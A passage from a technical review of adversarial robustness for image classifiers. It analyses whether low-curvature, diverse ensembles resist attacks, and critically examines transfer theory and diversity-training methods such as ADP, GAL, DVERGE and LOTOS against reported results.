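Reducing the activation's curvature therefore helped only up to a point. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower limit to capacity, because a network with very gentle activations is too close to linear to learn the task, and its clean accuracy drops too. They attribute the upper limit to a sharper loss over the weights, which they measured on networks trained with ordinary images. They did not measure input curvature, so their result does not bear on the argument behind CURE. They also trained each setting only once. The lower limit seems to conflict with Qin and colleagues' experiments, which used softplus, a smooth function whose second derivative never exceeds 0.25. Replacing ReLU with softplus raised the result for adversarial training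 from 46.89% to 49.79% and left the result for TRADES about the same. The best activation may well depend on the training recipe.

Walter and colleagues offer the strongest reason for caution about flatness over the weights. For the weights w of a network's last layer, they derived an exact expression for a standard measure of sharpness:

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \; \sum_j \hat{y}_j(1-\hat{y}_j) \; \sum_i \phi_i^2$$

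Here ŷ_j is the probability that the model gives to class j, and the φ_i are the features that the last layer receives. The middle factor depends only on the model's confidence, not on whether its answer is correct. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the model is undecided, 0.18 at 90% confidence and 0.02 at 99%. Walter and colleagues proved that low sharpness at an image guarantees a zone around it where the loss cannot change much, but the zone may be small. Outside this zone, they found that gradient attacks tend to move images from sharp regions into large flat ones where the model is confidently wrong. Walter, Adilova and colleagues had already seen attacks end in such regions, even on adversarially trained networks (*The Uncanny Valley*, 2024).

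## Why should several different models be harder to fool than one?

Low curvature protects each model individually, and the other half of the proposal is to make the models in the ensemble differ. If each model has its own weak spots, an attacker needs a single change to the input that exploits several of them at once. That change should be larger, or harder to find, than one that fools a single model.

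Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, put this in terms of sets. For an image x, let Adv_x(f) be the set of altered images within the budget that model f misclassifies. A change that fools all M members must lie in the overlap

$$\bigcap_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{Adv}_x(f_i)$$

Adding a member can shrink the overlap of all the members' fragile regions but never enlarge it, even if the new member is as fragile as the rest. In principle, then, the defender only has to keep these regions apart and doesn't have to make any member robust. A majority vote fails wherever more than half of the regions overlap, and an average can fail at a point that lies in only one.

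Researchers usually estimate the overlap by transferability, which is how often an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. A high transfer rate proves that the two models' sets of adversarial examples overlap, but a low rate doesn't rule out overlap, because the attack tests only one point from the first model's set for each image and the sets may still overlap elsewhere.

### Why attacks transfer

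The overlap argument grew out of research into why adversarial examples transfer between models. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many independent directions of attack exist around an image and how many of them two models share. They searched for mutually perpendicular changes that each raise the loss enough to cause a mistake.

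If the loss is linear, the number of mutually perpendicular directions an attacker can choose from depends only on how long a step the attacker is allowed, relative to the shortest step that would succeed. Suppose the attacker needs only a fraction α of the loss increase that a full-length step along the gradient would give. Then up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular full-length steps can each achieve that increase. If the allowed step is five times the minimum length, α is 1/5 and the attacker has up to 25 directions to choose from.

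On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. They found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image that fooled one fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks, which are more commonly used for images, shared far fewer directions (2 out of 15), but random combinations still fooled them 80% and 63% of the time.

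Tramèr and colleagues traced the transfer of attacks between models to decision boundaries that nearly coincide. In the direction of an attack, the average distance from a digit to the first network's boundary was 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. When they adversarially trained the second network, using the methods of the time, the gap grew to 0.63. An attacker allowed to move the digit a distance of 5 could still easily cross both boundaries. But they also built a variant of MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so vulnerable models are not necessarily vulnerable to the same attacks. The 2024 survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* still lists overlapping regions among the explanations for transfer, alongside similar features, weights and boundaries.

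Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identified what determines the strength of a transferred attack. Suppose an attacker takes a step of ℓ2 length ε along the gradient of a substitute model. If the target's loss is roughly linear, it rises by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, \|g\| \cos\theta$$

where g is the target's input gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attacker would gain ε‖g‖, so the cosine is the share of the damage that survives the transfer. A defender can therefore weaken transferred attacks by making the target's gradient smaller or by turning it away from the substitute's.

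Their third factor is how irregular the substitute's loss is. On a bumpy loss surface, the attack tends to stop at a local peak that exists only in that model. Simpler models with steadier losses made better substitutes in their experiments on digits, faces and Android malware. This is a problem for low-curvature ensembles because flattening a member makes it harder to fool, but also makes the adversarial examples computed on it more likely to work on the other members, unless those members' gradients point in different directions.

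### A worked case with linear members

The benefit of different gradients is simplest to calculate for M linear members, where curvature plays no part. Each member has the same margin c (the correct class's lead over its rival) and a gradient gᵢ of the same length g, pointing in the direction that reduces the margin. A change δ to the input then reduces the average margin from c to c − ḡᵀδ, where ḡ is the mean gradient. The shortest change that fools the average has ℓ2 length c/‖ḡ‖.

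If all the gradients are identical, this is c/g, the same as for one member. If they are orthogonal, Pythagoras gives ‖ḡ‖ = g/√M, so the distance grows by a factor of √M. When every pair of gradients has the same cosine similarity S, the distance is

$$\frac{c}{g}\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)S}}$$

Four orthogonal members double the distance, and sixteen quadruple it. Even a little similarity between members caps the gain. With S = 0.25, ten members increase the distance by a factor of 1.75, and adding more can never raise that factor above 2.

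When the members' gradients are orthogonal, the shortest attack on their average output moves the input equally far along each gradient and brings every member to its decision boundary at once. An attacker facing a majority vote can ignore some members, so fooling an ensemble of three requires a change only √2 times as long as fooling one member, compared with √3 times when the outputs are averaged.

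These gains hold for ℓ2, but orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee any gain under an ℓ∞ budget, where the distance is c/‖ḡ‖₁ and ‖ḡ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ḡ. Suppose each member depends on a separate set of pixels, and all the members' gradients have the same ℓ1 norm. The attacker can change every pixel by the full ε at once, so attacking one member doesn't weaken the attack on another. Averaging divides each of the M gradients by M, but their norms add up, so ‖ḡ‖₁ equals the norm of a single member's gradient and the distance doesn't change.

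Suppose instead that two members use every pixel, with gradient entries of +1 or −1. Orthogonality means they agree on exactly half the pixels. On the other half, any change that hurts one member helps the other equally, so the average gradient there is zero. The attacker can use only half the pixels and must change each one twice as much. A third orthogonal member of this kind gives no further protection under ℓ∞.

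| Two members | Gain in ℓ2 distance | Gain in ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal, on disjoint pixels | 1.41 | 1 |
| Orthogonal, all entries ±1 | 1.41 | 2 |

Most published ensemble defences face ℓ∞ attacks, against which an ensemble is protected when its models' gradients have opposite signs at the same pixels. The usual measure of diversity, the cosine between gradients, can't distinguish the two orthogonal rows because it is zero in both.

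In the formula, making the similarity negative increases the distance further. At S = −1/(M−1) the gradients cancel and the distance becomes infinite, but the ensemble then gives every image the same score, because an average of linear models is itself a linear model and this one has zero gradient. A single linear model with the averaged weights would be just as robust as the ensemble, so the √M gain doesn't really come from having several models.

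The pairwise cosines between the gradients of M models can all be pushed down only as far as −1/(M−1), which is close to zero in a large ensemble. Adam and Speciel conclude that minimising the cosines in a large ensemble is nearly the same as making the gradients orthogonal, which they expect separately trained models to have without any special training. If they are right, an ordinary ensemble already has most of the gain available from gradient angles. But ordinary ensembles, such as the twelve networks that Goodfellow's group attacked, are easy to fool.

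### The independence fallacy

Some arguments for ensembles, based on ordinary mistakes, imply a much larger gain than the modest √M. If three members each misclassify 10% of images independently, a majority vote misclassifies only 2.8%. The error falls exponentially as more such members are added.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, apply this reasoning to attacks. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that all perform nearly as well as the best one, often in different ways. They prove that if an attack fools each of k members with probability at most p, where p is below one half, and the members fail independently, then

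$$\Pr(\text{majority fooled}) \le \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

With p = 20%, this gives at most 8.6% for 11 members and about 0.001% for 51. The bound is correct, but it assumes that members fail independently. Hsu and colleagues also prove a version that allows any two members' failures to have a correlation of up to ρ. With p = 20% and ρ = 0.1, that bound never falls below 15%, however many members the ensemble has.

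Both theorems concern how many members a given attack happens to fool. A white-box attacker, who can read all the weights, chooses a change because it fools many members together. This violates the independence assumption by making the members' errors correlated, and it also raises p. A member that resists 90% of attacks aimed at the other members may resist none of the attacks designed to fool it too, and once p exceeds one half, neither theorem applies.

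The share of directions that harm every member can also mislead. A random direction has an even chance of reducing a given linear member's margin, so with M orthogonal gradients only 1 direction in 2^M reduces every margin, or 1 in 256 for eight members. Random guessing would rarely find such a direction, but an attacker can find the best one immediately by adding up the eight gradients, and the change needed is only 2.8 times as long as for a single member.

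Hsu and colleagues worked mainly with small decision trees. They argue that attacking many different trees at once takes a lot of computation and that a change that fools them all may not exist, but they do not claim that diversity stops every adaptive attack. Their main proposal is for the operator to switch to another model after discovering an attack, rather than to combine models in an ensemble. The computational obstacle is much smaller for neural networks, because an attacker can average the outputs of an ensemble's M members and run PGD on the result, which takes roughly M times as much computation as attacking one member.

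### Low transfer and joint failure

The clearest demonstration comes from Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), who trained sets of CIFAR-10 classifiers in *'What's in the box?!'* to be "adversarially disjoint", meaning that attacks on one should not fool the others. During training they moved each image along one model's gradient and penalised any resulting increase in another model's loss. They applied this penalty to every pair of models, and also penalised the cosine between their gradients.

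The method worked very well for transfer. The test used 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, the usual budget, on a set of four models. The attacks targeted each model alone, three of the six pairs, two of the four groups of three, and the full set. Each model's accuracy was then measured on the resulting images.

| Models used to compute the attack | Accuracy of those models | Accuracy of the others |
|---|---|---|
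| One | 0.0% | 88.8–95.8% |
| Two | 0.0% | 90.8–97.2% |
| Three | 0.0–0.1% | 96.9–98.4% |
| All four | 0.0–0.1% | – |

An attack that fooled three of the models had almost no effect on the fourth, but an attack on the averaged outputs of all four fooled every one of them on nearly every image. The four models' fragile regions therefore almost always overlapped somewhere within the perturbation budget, and attacks on fewer models missed the overlap because they weren't optimised to find it.

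The linear case explains how both can be true. If two members have orthogonal gradients, a step along one gradient doesn't change the other member's margin, so the attack doesn't transfer. But a diagonal step only 1.41 times as long fools both. Four members with orthogonal gradients would double the ℓ2 distance an attack needs, which is too little because an ordinary network already fails on nearly every image at half this budget.

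None of this refutes Abdelnabi and Fritz's defence, which was meant to give different users different models at random, so that an attacker who obtained one copy could not fool most of the others. They state that the models have no white-box robustness. But for an ensemble whose members all answer together, the last row is the relevant result, and pairwise transfer rates cannot replace it.

### Bounding transfer with similarity and smoothness

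Gradients describe a model only near one point, while an attack covers some distance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, bring in curvature to connect the two. They prove an upper bound on the probability that an adversarial example transfers between two models, F and G:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

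Transfer here means that both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. The symbols are as follows:

- ξ_F and ξ_G are the average losses of the two models on unaltered images.
- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model would have on any image if a wrong class were the correct one. It is large when neither model ever gives a wrong class much probability.
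- ε is the budget, in the ℓ2 norm.
- B is an upper limit on the length of either model's input gradient, for any input and any class.
- S̄ is the *largest* cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, over all inputs and classes.
- β is the smoothness of both models, an upper limit on how fast either gradient can change.

The bound holds only if the denominator is positive, so the theorem gives no guarantee when the budget ε is too large for the given B and β.

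The square root comes from the same geometry as the linear case. If two gradients are at an angle φ, any change to the input makes an angle of at least φ/2 with one of them, so its effect on at least one model is at most cos(φ/2) of the maximum. By the half-angle formula, this cosine equals √((1+S)/2), which is 1/√2 for orthogonal gradients, matching the √M result for M = 2. The 1 in the same bracket allows for the attack's other effect, making a wrong class more plausible. The term βε² covers the error in the linear approximation, which arises because the gradients vary along the way.

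A numerical example shows how the parts interact. Suppose both models have an average loss of 0.05, ℓ_min = 3, B = 3 and ε = 0.5. The upper bound on transfer is then:

| Smoothness β | S̄ = 0 | S̄ = 0.25 | S̄ = 0.5 | S̄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 32% | 50% | none |
| 0.5 | 32% | 53% | none | none |
| 1 | 53% | none | none | none |
| 1.5 | none | none | none | none |

"None" means the bound exceeds 100% or the condition on ε fails. The guarantee is useful only if the models are smooth and their gradients differ. This is the formal case for training for both properties together, and Yang and colleagues based a training method, also called TRS, on it.

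The numbers in the example favour the defence, however. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Because the budget is squared, βε² is then about 3β instead of 0.25β. Even with B at zero, ℓ_min = 3 would require β to be below 1.

The worst-case definitions are even harder to satisfy. A single input at which the gradients line up makes S̄ equal to 1, even if they are orthogonal at every training image. Measurements on a sample of images therefore give only lower bounds on S̄ and β. Similarly, if either model gives a wrong class 90% probability on a single image, ℓ_min is at most 0.105 and the guarantee almost disappears. Any realistic CIFAR-10 classifier makes some confident mistakes, so the theorem shows what a defender should train for but does not certify an actual ensemble.

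Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on transfer, which rises as the models' gradients become more similar and as the models become smoother. The effect of smoothness fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that models with steadier losses make better substitutes. Smoothing members whose gradients are alike could therefore make attacks transfer *more* reliably. The direction of these effects is more informative than the bound's value, which is zero or less even for two identical models, between which every successful attack transfers. The value is this low because the bound compares the most extreme values that the two models reach on different images.

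Accuracy also limits diversity. Two classifiers that are each wrong on at most 5% of images must agree on at least 90% of them. Yang and colleagues extend this to attacked images, provided the attack barely changes the distribution of images. If an attack shifts no event's probability by more than 5 percentage points and fools one such two-class model 90% of the time, it must fool the other at least 75% of the time. Pixel-level attacks often leave a statistical trace that natural images lack, which makes the shift large and the guarantee weak. But the more natural the altered images look statistically, the less two accurate models can disagree about them.

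### When gradients turn

Smoothness matters because gradients that are orthogonal at the original image may not stay orthogonal away from it. Two orthogonal gradients of length 1 can become parallel once each has changed by about 0.71, and β limits how fast they can change as the attacker moves away from the image. With β = 1, the attacker has to move at least 0.71 before the gradients can line up. With β = 10, they can line up within 0.071. Once they do, a single direction raises both losses, which measuring the gradients only at the original image would not reveal.

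Yang and colleagues give an extreme example in which two decision boundaries are orthogonal almost everywhere and yet arbitrarily close together. The boundaries are like two fine zigzags running side by side, one going up wherever the other goes down. Any step long enough to cross one soon crosses the other. Low curvature rules this out, because a smooth boundary cannot keep turning so sharply.

An experiment by Abdelnabi and Fritz fits this account. They trained three models with only a penalty on the cosine between their gradients, and measured how well seven-step PGD attacks transferred between them. Accuracy under transferred attacks reached 30–40% in the first few epochs, then fell to 21% by the end of training, although the cosine penalty was still improving. The models had learned different gradients at the training images but had not become harder to fool with each other's adversarial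 examples. Training with only the penalty on transfer gave 85.9% accuracy, and using both penalties gave 96.2%. Abdelnabi and Fritz attribute the failure of the cosine penalty to its linear approximation, because two orthogonal directions on a curved loss surface can both raise the same model's loss. They did not test this explanation directly, since they did not measure curvature.

The theorem also indicates how smooth the models must be before it shows any benefit from orthogonal gradients. A simpler argument already limits how often one model can fail. If the model's gradient is never longer than B, an attack can raise the loss on the correct class by at most εB and lower the loss on a wrong class by the same amount, so the model can fail only on images where its original loss was at least ℓ_min − 2εB. An example that transfers must fool this model too, so the same limit applies to transfer,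 whether or not the models are diverse. For two models with orthogonal gradients and equal average losses, the theorem's transfer bound can improve on this limit only if βε is less than about 0.29B, which means that neither gradient may change by more than about 29% of its maximum length across the whole attack budget.

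## How are ensembles trained to differ, and how much does that alone help?

The members of an ordinary ensemble start from different random weights but usually learn to rely on much the same patterns. To make them differ, researchers train the members together and add a similarity penalty to their ordinary losses. The weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between diversity and accuracy on unaltered images.

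The methods differ mainly in whether they compare the members' wrong answers, their input gradients, the image patterns they rely on, or their layers. Most were designed to stop transfer attacks, and some of these were never tested against a white-box attack on the whole ensemble.

### Different wrong answers

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared how members spread probability over the wrong classes. If every member's second choice for a photograph of a cat is "dog", one push towards "dog" may fool them all, but it should fool fewer of them if their second choices differ. The comparison leaves out the correct class because making members disagree about it would reduce accuracy.

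To compute the measure, take each member's probabilities, delete the entry for the correct class and scale the rest to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^\top M)$$

This is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. It is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if any one of them is a combination of the others.

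Suppose three ensemble members classify an image of a cat, and each gives "cat" a probability of 70%. The table shows three ways they could divide the remaining 30% among the other classes, which are dog, car and ship.

| Dog / car / ship, member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Cosine between members | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 / 10% | 10 / 10 / 10% | 10 / 10 / 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 20 / 5 / 5% | 5 / 20 / 5% | 5 / 5 / 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
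| 30 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 30 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 30% | 0 | 1 |

With three members and the same cosine s between every pair, the determinant is (1 − s)²(1 + 2s). In the middle row, s is 0.5, so the determinant is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The ensemble's average is 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% in all three rows, so diversity can rise from 0 to 1 without changing the output for the image.

The scaling step also makes the measure ignore how much probability the wrong classes get. Members that give "cat" 99.7% and put the last 0.3% on different classes also score 1. Pang and colleagues prove that, if the determinant is the only extra term, the best solution is still for every member to give the correct class 100%. They therefore add the entropy of the averaged output, which is high when the probability is spread widely. Training subtracts the following reward, called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from the members'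 losses:

$$\mathrm{ADP} = \alpha\, H(\text{average output}) + \beta \log(\mathrm{ED})$$

The entropy term makes members less confident. At the paper's setting of α = 2, the formula gives an ideal confidence of about 59% for each of three CIFAR-10 members. Each member would then divide the other 41% among three wrong classes not shared with the other members.

They tested three ResNet-20s, a small 20-layer network, with white-box attacks of ten steps. These are the CIFAR-10 results under PGD:

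| Budget | Plain ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| ε = 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

The entropy term alone gave about four fifths of the gain. Pang and colleagues point out that this term also raises measured diversity, so the gain may still come from diversity, but it could also come from lower confidence. On CIFAR-100, ADP raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 only from 11.7% to 18.3%. They attribute this smaller gain to the tiny probability that each of the 99 wrong classes receives.

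The attack was also weak. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value by at most ε, so an attack that starts from a random point often cannot reach the opposite edge of the allowed range. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) retrained ADP and attacked it with 50 larger steps from five random starts. At ε = 0.01, the three-member ensemble kept 9.3% accuracy instead of 48.4%, and a plain ensemble kept 1.1%. Attacks designed for ADP later broke it.

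### Different input gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised similar gradients directly. Ideally they would minimise the largest cosine similarity between any two members' input gradients. A maximum is awkward to train on because it depends on only one pair at a time, so they used a smooth substitute, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

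$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\cos(g_a, g_b)\right)$$

The exponential gives more weight to pairs with similar gradients, but a pair with identical gradients counts only about 2.7 times as much as an orthogonal pair. GAL also requires an activation function other than ReLU, because ReLU makes many entries of the input gradients zero, which gives the penalty little to train on. Kariyappa and Qureshi used leaky ReLU instead, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They also added noisy copies of the training images so that the gradients would differ near each image as well as at it.

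The tests of five-member ensembles used only transfer attacks, computed on a separately trained ensemble of the same architecture. With ResNet-20 members at ε = 0.03, the most damaging of five attacks left the plain ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. At ε = 0.09 the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

Huang, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles*, tested a similar penalty under white-box attacks. Their dispersed ensemble gradients (DEG) penalty sums the cosines over all pairs. They combined it with priority diversified dropout (PDD), which makes members rely on different internal features.

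Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training. PDD instead groups the units in each member's last hidden layer into intervals by how strongly they respond, and assigns each member one of the intervals containing the most units. The member keeps units in its own interval with 90% probability and other units with at most 10%. One member may therefore learn to classify from strongly active units and another from weakly active ones.

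The tests used three ResNet-18s and ten-step attacks. Under PGD at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Plain | ADP | DEG alone | PDD alone | PDD and DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 10.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% | 29.9% |

Spreading the gradients (DEG) gave no protection by itself, but it added more than seven points when combined with PDD. DEG was also the slowest part, taking 703 seconds per epoch compared with 93 for PDD and 54 for plain training.

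Even the combined result is doubtful. In these tests, ten-step PGD brought the ensemble's accuracy to zero only at ε = 0.32, about eight times the perturbation size needed for the plain ensemble. Adversarially trained models fail almost completely at much smaller perturbations, so the attack was probably missing adversarial examples.

### Different non-robust features

Yang and colleagues argued that neither output probabilities nor gradients capture the weaknesses that members share. They built on the idea that classifiers use *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict an image's class but that people don't notice and small changes can alter. Networks trained separately on the same images tend to learn similar non-robust features, so one attack can fool several of them. Their method, DVERGE (diversifying vulnerabilities for enhanced robust generation of ensembles), tries to give each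 member different non-robust features.

It starts from members that have already learned the task, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick two random training images, for example a source image of a car and a target image of a dog. Pick a random layer for each epoch.
2. For each member, change the car slightly until the member's response at that layer is as close as possible to its response to the dog. The search uses ten steps of PGD and stays within a fixed ℓ∞ budget.
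3. Train every *other* member to classify the altered image as a car.

The altered image still looks like a car to a person, but the first member tends to see a dog because the image now contains the non-robust features that this member associates with the dog. For member i, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{j \ne i} L_i\left(x'_j,\, y_s\right)$$

where x′ⱼ is the image altered against member j and y_s is the source label, "car". Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding members for *not* seeing a dog. That reward has no upper limit, so training could diverge, and they asked for the correct label instead.

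They then attacked whole ensembles of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with 50-step white-box PGD. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 0.01, which *Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) reproduced from the DVERGE experiments.

| Members | Plain | ADP | GAL | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 9.6% | 11.4% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 11.8% | 31.7% | 48.9% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 12.0% | 37.0% | 57.9% |

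The averages over three runs in the DVERGE paper differ from these figures by at most 2.6 percentage points. For eight members, the averages are 2.8%, 12.7%, 38.8% and 56.5%.

DVERGE clearly did best, and it gained more from extra members than ADP did, but its robustness falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows. Averaged over three runs, its eight-member ensemble was 26.3% accurate at ε = 0.02 and 10.7% accurate at ε = 0.03, which is just under the usual 8/255. An eight-member ensemble that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially was 48.9% accurate at ε = 0.03, but it classified only 79.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.1% for DVERGE.

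DVERGE did much better against transfer attacks, which it was designed to resist. Yang and colleagues used plain ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each test image, and counted an image as correct only if none of them fooled the ensemble being tested. At ε = 0.03, an ensemble of eight DVERGE models had 65.0% accuracy, while the plain ensemble had 0%. DVERGE's accuracy fell to 32.0% when the attacker knew the training method and used it to train substitute models, even without access to the weights.

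### Why DVERGE is partly adversarial training

The altered car is an adversarial example because it still shows a car, but PGD has changed it within an ℓ∞ budget to push one member towards calling it a dog. Training another member to call it a car is adversarial training with attacks generated against other members of the ensemble. The budget is also large, at 0.07 for three members and 0.05 for five or eight, compared with the usual 0.031.

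Yang and colleagues say that DVERGE differs fundamentally from ordinary adversarial training. In adversarial training, a model trains on attacks against itself, so it has to stop relying on features that those attacks can change, whereas a DVERGE member trains on attacks against other members and can resist them by relying on different non-robust features. This would explain why DVERGE loses less accuracy on unaltered images. But nothing in the loss prevents a member from learning robust features instead, and some members seem to have done so. Individual members gained noticeable white-box robustness when the researchers altered images using only an early layer, a result the researchers called surprising.

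Ensemble-in-One gives stronger evidence that DVERGE's loss does more than diversify. Cai and colleagues replaced each convolutional layer of a network with several copies, so that picking one copy per layer gives a complete network. With two copies per layer, a ResNet-20 contains 524,288 possible networks. They used DVERGE's loss to train randomly chosen networks, each on images altered against the others, and then kept only one for use. They report that it consistently did better than the earlier ensembles, including DVERGE. A single network cannot benefit from disagreement between members, so its robustness must come from its training. DVERGE's 57.9% therefore does not measure the effect of diversity alone.

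The method also takes much longer to train as members are added, because each member trains on images made from every other one. Cai and colleagues put the training time at 11 hours for three members and about 50 hours for eight.

### Different layers

In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) first clipped the spectral norm of each layer (the largest factor by which it can stretch its input) to 1. This limits the slope of the whole network rather than its curvature. The clipped ResNet-18s were individually harder to fool, but as a side effect, attacks transferred between them more often.

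They support this with a short theoretical argument. If neither model's loss can change faster than L per unit of distance, the gap between their average losses under an attack of size ε is at most 2Lε plus the gap on unaltered images. A smaller L therefore forces the models to behave more alike. The bound would also shrink if the attack harmed neither model, so the measured transfer rates are better evidence than the theorem. Those rates also agree with the theory behind TRS, which predicts more transfer between smoother models with similar gradients.

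LOTOS (layer-wise orthogonalization for training robust ensembles) counters this effect by comparing matching layers. If A and B are the same layer in two members, there is one input direction, v_A, that A amplifies most, and another, v_B, that B amplifies most. The penalty is

$$\max(0, \|A v_B\| - m) + \max(0, \|B v_A\| - m)$$

where m is the largest response the designer allows. The penalty is zero when each layer nearly ignores the direction to which the other responds most strongly. An attacker who exploits that direction in one member should then have little effect on the other. One direction per layer was enough in their experiments, and applying the penalty to the first layer alone reduced transfer about as much as applying it to every convolutional layer. Since every network's first layer receives the same image, this also works for members with different architectures.

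The main test used transfer attacks with 50 PGD steps on ensembles of three ResNet-18s, and counted only images that the ensemble originally classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 30.3% for the plain ensemble, 35.2% with clipping and 36.3% with LOTOS. Clipping accounts for nearly five of the six points of improvement, and the remaining point is about as large as the variation between runs.

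LOTOS made a larger difference in networks without batch normalisation, a component that rescales signals between layers and makes clipping less accurate:

| Members | Plain | Clipped | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.4% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 9 | 17.0% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

Adding members barely helped the plain and clipped ensembles but improved LOTOS by 13 points. This is good evidence that diversity helps against transfer attacks. It does not show white-box robustness, because the attacks that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call white-box are computed on one member and used against another.

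### Do the measures predict robustness?

Adam and Speciel proposed a gradient diversity rating and reported that ensembles with better ratings were harder to fool. Other experiments give less reason to trust such measures.

Huang and colleagues measured how often ensemble members disagree about unaltered test images. With three members, their measure is the share of images that some members classify correctly and others don't. The table compares this share with robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02.

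| Three members | Disagreement, CIFAR-100 | Robust accuracy | Disagreement, Tiny-ImageNet | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19.1% | 2.9% | 25.5% | 5.3% |
| ADP | 21.6% | 10.9% | 30.8% | 3.8% |
| PDD | 24.3% | 22.4% | 39.0% | – |
| PDD and DEG | 22.8% | 29.9% | 41.2% | 17.5% |

Members of the most robust ensembles disagree more than those of plain ensembles, but more disagreement doesn't reliably mean more robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, ADP's members disagreed more than the plain ensemble's, yet ADP was less robust. On CIFAR-100, adding DEG to PDD reduced disagreement and raised robust accuracy.

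Transfer rates are no better at predicting white-box robustness, as Abdelnabi and Fritz's disjoint models showed. In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member at ε = 0.03 also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP. But a white-box attack on the whole DVERGE ensemble at the same ε reduced its accuracy to 2.2%.

More diversity training can reduce white-box robustness. When Yang and colleagues raised DVERGE's training budget from 0.05 to 0.07 for an eight-member ensemble, accuracy under transfer attacks at ε = 0.03 rose from 63.6% to 71.3%, but white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 fell from 57.9% to 52.4%. They suspect the larger budget made some pairs of members more alike. In one five-member ensemble, 79% of the adversarial examples for one member also fooled another, although attacks had become less likely to transfer between most pairs.

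### Diversity in newer defences

Researchers still use diversity, though often with other protections. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes two more recent approaches. One uses adversarial training against publicly available models, and the other combines diverse internal representations with faster but weaker attacks during training.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses diversity to protect the object detectors in self-driving cars. The attacker sticks a printed patch on a stop sign to hide the sign from the detector. The patch can look like almost anything, but the attacker can't alter the rest of the image, so the results are not comparable with those for attacks that make small changes to every pixel.

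AdROD generates a new set of detectors from random noise for each video frame. It diversifies them in two ways. Weight diversity penalises correlation between the detectors' weights. Functional diversity shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image, in a different order for each detector, and trains each one to work with its own order. The table shows how often the patch succeeded:

| Defence | Attack success |
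|---|---|
| None | 72.8% |
| Weight diversity only | 61.3% |
| Functional diversity only | 49.8% |
| Both | 19.5% |

Neither kind of diversity was enough by itself. But the attacker in these tests designed the patch against the original, undefended detector, so the results in the table show resistance to transfer. Combining the two kinds also reduced detection accuracy on ordinary images from 0.562 to 0.424 on a standard 0-to-1 score, though merging the detectors' outputs more selectively brought it back to 0.541.

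Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about the defence, including the network that generates the detectors, except the new random noise drawn for each frame. Carlini and colleagues' rules allow a defence to keep this noise secret. The best attack under these conditions succeeded 25.7% of the time.

That figure may understate the danger. When the attacker designed the patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, success fell to 15.3%, below the 19.5% for an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. The same patch hid the sign from the undefended detector only 22.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the diversity makes it harder to find one patch that works on every detector. But an attacker who knows about the defence can always use the patch designed without that knowledge, so a lower success rate means the search performed poorly, and a better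 search might find more damaging patches.

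## What happens when low curvature and diversity are trained together?

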